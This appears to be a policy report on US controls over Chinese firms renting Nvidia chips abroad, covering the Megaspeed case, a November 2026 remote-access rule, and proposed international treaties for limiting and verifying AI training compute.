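Some of this capacity served Chinese developers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their most advanced models in Southeast Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. Training abroad had grown steadily since Washington restricted the H20 that April. ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*, which relays the report, adds that the two companies also served foreign customers from the region and were expanding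 in the Middle East. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its models in China, partly on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled. Chinese law also bars companies from sending personal data abroad to adapt a model for local customers, so that work stayed in China.

In one case, engineers from a Chinese company carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, developed models there on American chips and planned to take the results home, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025). No chip entered China, so neither customs checks nor location tracking would have detected this.

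Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent, because cloud providers do not publish customer lists. The figures below come from ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress. ServerNews reported the institute's estimates, citing the South China Morning Post.

| Estimate | Rented abroad (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million | More than a third |
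| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 22 per cent |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32 per cent |

The estimates for 2026 agree fairly well on the amount of rented computing power. ChinaTalk's percentage fell mainly because its estimate of China's other computing power rose, not because Chinese companies rented less. The Institute for Progress made its 2027 projection before the November rule, so the projection is better read as an estimate of what the rule might prevent.

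Rented chips matter more for training than these percentages suggest. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts them at about a third of the computing power that China can use for the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The developers could only have obtained these chips by renting or smuggling them.

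### Proposals that stalled

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have given officials information without barring anyone from renting. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* objected that an American privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, prohibits providers from handing over some of these details without a subpoena or similar order. In April 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling for a customer-identity scheme, arguing that nobody could judge the chip controls without knowing how much computing power China rented.

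The Remote Access Security Act would go further by changing the legal definition of an export to include remote access. According to Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. It has not become law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw an advantage in the bill covering data centres in the United States as well as abroad. If Congress blocked only rentals abroad, Chinese companies would have a reason to rent in the United States instead.

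The administration also considered restricting chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Its July 2025 draft left open what security conditions overseas data centres should meet, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The administration had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule two months earlier. Chinese companies had well over a year to rent computing abroad with little obstruction.

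### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Alice Huang, an executive later central to the case, took a controlling stake in 2023, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years (The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026)). That sum would buy about 136,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade indictment.

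The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs that chips might be going to China. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* takes this sequence from the two departments' joint statement of 17 November 2026. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

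Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It says that its business is lawful and complies with American controls, that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and that it has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation.

Nvidia's own ban was weaker than an Entity List entry, which would have bound every supplier. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who modelled Huawei's output, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and asked whether Nvidia's ban covered its subsidiaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but the decision lay with Commerce. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a critical account from a conservative outlet, also relays a New York Times report that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work in 2025.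 If so, the request might explain some of the delay, because prosecutors sometimes hold back a public sanction to protect a case. Commerce had given no reason for the delay.

The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Press reports described personal ties between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). Some American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and promised to cooperate with an internal inquiry. Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

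Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also came under pressure. The New York Times alleged that he had tried to weaken the chip restrictions. It also described a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, expected to supply a large Chinese technology company. The centre's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*). The departments' joint statement credited Lutnick's and Blanche's leadership for the Megaspeed investigation.

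On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. These were Commerce's first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The same day, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang after President Trump intervened on his behalf. The board said senior officials had assured it that his return posed no risk to national security, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Democrats in Congress opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation.

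McGuire argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and Commerce had left out the designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already brings advanced chips under American law wherever they are made. If so, any gap would involve only weaker chips. Because of the listing, Commerce will also probably refuse applications to supply Megaspeed, whereas it considers applications to supply other Malaysian buyers individually.

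Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing. Megaspeed could still use the chips it already had during that time, and an Entity List entry does not remove them.

### What the November rule requires

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. It took effect on 19 November. Its main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and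 Iran.

The limit is 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre can rent 758 of these chips to Chinese companies without crossing it. For the faster B300, the number is about 214, just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive more than twice that limit each year without a licence.

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about five months on 758 H100s. Training a model with 20 times as much compute, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, would take more than eight years at the same efficiency. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs but still allows training models that were impressive less than two years earlier.

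**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. If the sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one, the rule counts them together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether an operator must add up what it rents to different customers. If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, the limit could apply to the 7.9 million TPP that each company rents or to their combined 15.8 million.

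**What counts as knowing.** In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. A supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt.

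The restriction also covers customers' customers. It can apply if a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, or supplies a model to a Chinese company. Data centres may have to rewrite their contracts to find out whom their customers serve.

If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer above the limit after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and whoever holds the chips needs a licence. Existing rentals are not permanently exempt. Their operators must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide case by case but has not published the factors it will consider.

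Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them. In reviewing applications, BIS considers how good the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). If the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the exporter needs no licence but must send BIS a monthly report on the chips, the parties and the destination. The UAE keeps the treatment it received in July, and buyers there that still need a licence can expect approval, according to The Legal 500.

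A data centre can exceed the limit if the customer uses the chips only for recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest things, as in an online shop or a video app, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This exception does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. Katten notes that the exception is inconsistent with the rule's introduction, which suggests that such customers will need a licence after 90 days.

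The following cases show how these provisions combine, assuming that Alibaba is the data centre's only Chinese customer and uses the chips for more than product recommendations.

| Case | Licence needed under the rule? |
|---|---|
| A German company buys H100s for a data centre in Germany with no customers from embargoed countries | No |
| The German data centre rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba | Yes |
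| A Malaysian company buys H100s for a data centre in Malaysia | Yes, whoever its customers are |
| Microsoft buys H100s for a data centre in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report monthly |
| Microsoft rents 1,000 of those H100s to Alibaba | Yes |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba | Apparently not |

The November rule also tightens the January 2025 controls on foundries. Those controls let a foundry avoid needing a licence by having certain companies vouch for a chip's transistor count. The new rule removes two of these routes when the designer or its parent is in China, any of the five named countries or various other places. In those cases, the foundry can generally avoid needing a licence only if BIS has approved or authorised the designer itself. This makes it harder to hide a Chinese chip project behind a design company in Singapore, but it also affects unrelated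 firms. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot get the temporary "authorised" status open to those in Taiwan and close partner countries, so any that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS can already control a shipment of chips based on how the buyer will use them, so its authority to require a licence for new shipments is fairly clear. Treating a change of customer as a "transfer" is a bolder legal claim, because the chip stays in the same rack and the same company owns it. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access.

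A foreign operator that loses a large Chinese customer would have a reason to sue, but needing BIS's approval for its next shipment of chips might discourage it. If a court did strike down the provision on installed chips, BIS could still refuse licences for new ones, which would have a growing effect over a few years as the old chips became obsolete. Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Act.

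### Responses in Asia and in the industry

Malaysia's permits of July 2025 cover the movement of chips but not who rents them. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This could help to detect smuggling, because it would be suspicious if a building had imported 10,000 chips but drew enough power for only 2,000. It would reveal little about rentals, because chips draw the same power whoever is using them, and a large rental may not draw much. At the power use per chip of the cluster that Sastry and colleagues described, 758 H100s draw less than a megawatt.

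Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it tried to trace servers. It had complained that the United States gave it little help with its investigation. Poor cooperation could also weaken the new rule, because BIS agents cannot easily search a foreign data centre without local police.

BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. These threats give Malaysia and Singapore a reason to help stop evasion. But import restrictions would turn a dispute about chips into a general trade dispute, and a government might then prefer to find as little evasion as possible.

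China's leaders may dislike the rule less than their threats of countermeasures suggest, because companies that can no longer rent computing abroad have more reason to buy from Huawei.

Nvidia had lobbied against restrictions on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. It has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips being rented. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese developers had tried to secure capacity abroad before the rule appeared. Because the rule does not exempt existing contracts, the rush will have gained them about three months at most, unless BIS grants licences or fails to enforce the deadline.

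BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify whether the rule covers data centres in the United States. President Trump has separately talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear whether this will become policy.

### What depends on enforcement abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could extend the United States' lead in AI by about six months if Commerce enforces it. The rule closes the simplest route, in which a well-known Chinese company openly rents thousands of chips from a foreign operator. Such a contract is hard to hide from the operator, and an operator that wants more Nvidia chips has a lot to lose by breaking the rule.

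Hidden ownership is a harder problem. The operator has to ask who controls its customer, but the customer supplies the answers, and defendants in the smuggling cases allegedly invented theirs. A company registered in Singapore can also come under Chinese control after it signs the contract. Investigators have some advantages over those who trace smuggled chips, because the hardware stays in one place and the operator's records may show how it has been used. But they still need access to those records, and a case can move slowly even after agents have visited the company and questioned its chief executive, as happened with Megaspeed.

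The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a company may stay below it by renting modest amounts from several unconnected operators. Computing power split this way would be of limited use for a very large training run, which works best when the chips have fast connections, but more useful for running finished models or for smaller experiments. BIS could count everything a customer rents worldwide, but operators in many countries would then have to report to it or to each other.

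A smaller gap, for now, is that the rule covers foreign servers only if they contain American chips. Chinese operators could fill a Malaysian data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips instead, though BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere risks breaking American law. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so few are likely to be available abroad. The Institute for Progress expected American designs to provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power in 2027. The rule will have less effect as that share falls.

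The rule also contradicts the administration's own sales policy. Washington gave each approved Chinese buyer an allowance of 75,000 H200s, about 99 times what one foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Yet a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one, because the operator can cut off the customer the same day. If security were the only consideration, the stricter rule would apply to sales. BIS could reduce the contradiction by granting licences for well-monitored rentals, which its case-by-case policy allows.

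### Security and the American cloud companies

The exemption for American buyers in the five named countries helps Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete with local firms, which have to wait for a licence. The security argument for it is reasonable. A large American company is unlikely to sell its chips to smugglers, and if it did, prosecutors could reach its executives and records without another government's help. The exemption covers only the country licences, so American companies are subject to the same 12 million TPP limit as anyone else when they rent out chips abroad. The limit matters in practice because, according to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, with a big shared cluster in Southeast Asia.

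The exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a small American firm with poor security qualifies while a Malaysian firm with good security does not. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian operator could have earned trusted status by meeting published standards. The November rule abolished that status for data centres, although a more general programme for trusted buyers remains. Extending the exemption to any operator that passed an inspection would address the same risk of diversion and give local companies a reason to improve their security.

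Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips provided that one or more approved American companies ran the data centre and the cloud service. Bangkok Post reported the remark in connection with the draft controls on Malaysia and Thailand. Such a condition would favour American firms even in countries with no record of diversion, which is hard to explain by security alone. The final rule is milder, since operators in most countries can still buy chips without American ownership, but it still protects American firms' market share more than security requires.

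The treatment of data centres in the United States supports the same conclusion. If the rule does not cover them, a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia could move its work to Virginia, as the Carnegie Endowment warned before the rule appeared. American officials could more easily monitor the company there and order the provider to cut it off. Until they did, the company would still have the computing power, and an American provider would earn the revenue.

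## Proposals for an international compute regime, 2025–2026

China never agreed to the American chip controls, so it has no duty to help enforce them, and companies there can sell smuggled chips openly. An agreement that China had joined might change that. Several groups of researchers have proposed what such an agreement could limit and how governments could check each other's compliance, but no government has adopted these proposals. In 2026 the United States and China began to talk about AI risk, but nothing they have announced limits computing power.

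### Three designs

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superhuman AI built with current methods would likely cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition governed by a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. At peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

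The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it necessary, because they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years. If a state broke the rules during the halt, which might last for decades, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project.

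*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments build a "pause button" for pausing large training runs worldwide. The limit on training runs would be set at 10^25 FLOP. Chips would contain a tamper-proof cap on computation and would need periodic licences to keep working. Governments would also keep a global register of chips, require sellers to check buyers, and limit how many chips factories make. Regulators who found a breach could seize the chips or fine the data centre. Experts would revise the limit when developers learned to match earlier results with less compute.

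Aarne and Petrie propose an international agreement based on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG is a second processor sealed in with an AI chip. It could prove facts about the chip's work, such as the size of a training run, to outsiders without revealing the model. Ideally, every state able to make AI chips would join the agreement. In one version, the devices only report, and states punish anyone who breaks the rules or stops reporting. In the other, the devices block forbidden work. The major powers would all have to sign any change to the rules, and each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months so that nobody could keep using an old one.

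Aarne and Petrie also model whether a state would keep such an agreement. In a simplified version of their calculation, the present balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first side to defect wins 75 per cent of the time, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, slightly more than the 1 from staying in the agreement. An 11 per cent risk of catastrophe during the race would cancel that advantage. But a government that valued winning at 2 would defect unless it estimated the risk at more than 33 per cent, and one that saw no risk would defect at either value.

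### How the checks would fit together

A registry would record each AI chip from the factory onwards. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Electricity records, satellite photographs and infrared images would help to find undeclared sites, and hardware features would show what the declared chips were doing. Governments would need all of these methods because owners can lie to a registry and satellite images do not show what is inside a building.

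*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator could account for its chips' time. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and training runs are limited to 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 280,000 chip-hours at peak speed, less than 4 per cent of the total, so the operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of its chip time to rule out a breach. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, about 61 per cent would be enough. Inspectors could check the account by rerunning some of the work in a data centre both sides trusted, but Scher and Thiergart admit that creating one would be difficult.

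They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still send answers to users but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Ansari notes that Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt this would work for long, because training across dispersed sites keeps improving.

Ansari graded 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones below matter most for a treaty.

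| Mechanism | What it would show or do | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Confirm that declared chips are present | Usable now |
| Electricity monitoring | Reveal large computing sites, but not their purpose | Usable now |
| Software that classifies work from power and network data | Distinguish training from other computing | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry | Show who owns each chip | Needs engineering, not new research |
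| Location checks by timing signals | Show roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering, not new research |
| Operation counter inside the chip | Measure total training compute | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Cryptographic record of training | Show that a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | Prove several facts about a chip's work | Needs research |
| Off-switch inside the chip | Stop forbidden work | Needs research |
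| Joint cryptographic approval of large training runs | Prevent one state from starting a run alone | Only an idea |

The classification software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Most verification methods that work today require states to let foreigners enter their data centres or see their records. The hardware that could make this less intrusive does not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that developing it would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough new chips to replace the old ones. If work began in 2026, the system would be ready between about 2031 and 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, chipmaking is too widespread by about 2032 for governments to impose such a design on everyone.

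### Chips that governments would have to find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but had linked only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

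Satellite images help find only large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

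A hidden site matters more when the training limit is lower. Two other proposals in the comparison, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to reach each limit at peak speed. Real training runs would take longer.

| Limit (FLOP) | Proposed by | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
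|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 32 years | 3 years |

Satellites could help to police a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, but this would allow a run using about 15 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit far more training runs, but a developer could exceed it in under two weeks at a site too small for satellites to find. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to find such sites.

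If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to find existing chips only once. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to cover most of these, because a few large companies own the vast majority. Smuggled chips would be harder to include. Their owners would have to reveal hundreds of thousands of chips that US law barred them from having, and the US government could use the list to prosecute suppliers unless it promised not to.

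### States that stay out or make their own chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. To bring in other states, the coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, threaten sanctions, and refuse to sell them chips. The agreement would still depend on export controls, which smugglers would try to evade, but China would help enforce them.

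An agreement also offers a way to supervise the chips China makes for itself, which export controls cannot do. With Beijing's consent, inspectors could monitor SMIC's factories in the same way as TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because few plants can make advanced chips, and such plants are too large and complex to build in secret. However, they count only three producers of high-bandwidth memory, none of them Chinese. China's CXMT was preparing to become another in late 2026, so the number of factories to inspect is likely to grow.

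China could later withdraw its consent. Aarne and Petrie concede that no flexHEG could stop a state with its own chip industry from resuming production of unrestricted chips, although others would have some time to react while it built up a stock of them. If either the United States or China broke the agreement, the most credible penalty would be for the other to stop complying too, which would restart the race.

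### Who could switch the chips off

A chip that needed its licence renewed regularly would be less useful to smugglers, because the issuer could refuse renewal if the chip went missing. But the issuer could also shut down another country's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Ansari doubts that engineering alone can overcome this objection. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about remote shut-off in 2025, and the order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other governments reason to worry.

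Aarne and Petrie would divide the authority to license chips among several states. If five states could each issue licences and a chip needed only one, it would stop working only if all five refused. The United States could not shut down China's chips on its own, but a cheat would need only one friendly issuer to keep its chips running. If a chip needed all five licences, any single issuer could disable it. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips should always be able to run in small clusters and to do work that the issuers had already approved.

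Sharing the keys would achieve little if one state had hidden a back door in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose either that engineers from rival countries design the security features together and justify every choice, or that each device contain a processor from each bloc and lock if the two disagree. The two-processor design would make it hard for either side to secretly approve forbidden work, but it seems to offer weaker protection against sabotage, since a bloc could lock the other side's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers.

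Examiners would also test one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 5,000, the chance would be over 99 per cent.

Governments could also misuse verification at home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that they could use these methods for harmful purposes. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers and centralising AI infrastructure could help an authoritarian government, but they think uncontrolled development of superhuman AI would concentrate power far more.

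### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires all other members to give up nuclear weapons. In return, the others may use civilian nuclear technology under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the other members complain that the five have not kept that promise.

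Scher and colleagues' draft similarly offers benefits in exchange for inspection. It is more equal in one way, because the United States and China would accept the same training limit as everyone else. But those two governments would initially control the council. States that already had strong models could also keep using them, while latecomers could not lawfully train equivalents.

AI chips, like nuclear material, are expensive and countable, have peaceful uses and come from few suppliers. But border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, whereas AI chips look like other electronics. A thief can also copy a model's weights, which is impossible with plutonium. And the amount of plutonium the IAEA considers enough to make a bomb has been 8 kilograms for decades, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

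The IAEA works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Ansari therefore suggests aiming for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof chips. A state could probably defeat the protection on a few chips in a laboratory, but it would be much harder to do this to thousands of chips without inspectors noticing.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* (2026), the Americans wanted to talk about risks and the Chinese wanted the chip restrictions lifted. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, President Trump said the two countries might work together on limits for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a future protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Beijing did not immediately confirm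 either idea.

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September, officials agreed to open a dialogue on AI. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the United States also proposed that the two governments notify each other of certain AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said he did not want to open up American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

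The reported "minimum guardrails" come from an interview Trump gave NBC after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails would be good to have but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails", again without details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

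Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

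None of these reported understandings covers compute. They do not limit training or require either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened controls on rented chips, and Bessent said it would keep restricting sales of advanced ones. Compute monitoring would also be a poor way to verify compliance with the military understanding. Aarne and Petrie consider fitting drones with sealed processors that could prove a human was involved, but call the idea speculative.

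The incident channel could still be a useful first step. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

The Geneva talks suggest that the controls can hinder an agreement, since China wanted to discuss them and the United States did not. China also has reason to fear that a register of its chips would help Washington tighten the controls. If the controls have sped up China's domestic chip production, they have also increased the number of factories that a future agreement would have to cover.

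On the other hand, Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. They add that if the controls and strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while, without a treaty. Officials could also gain practice that would be useful later. Avellar and Grunewald note that methods for checking exported chips could help monitor an international agreement.

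Washington could offer to relax its export controls in exchange for Chinese participation. Beijing was already turning away H200s in 2026, so offering similar chips would probably not be enough. Chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory would be more tempting, because shortages of them limit what Huawei can make. But selling China the tools would help it build an independent chip industry, which could later let it leave the agreement.

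The United States would also have to want a limit. Aarne and Petrie expect countries that are behind in AI to seek guarantees that preserve the balance of power, and leading countries to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten anyone. Trump's remarks in September fit the second position. He cited an American lead of a year or more as his reason for not opening up to China. If the chip controls help maintain that lead, they give China more reason to seek a limit on AI and the United States less reason to accept one.
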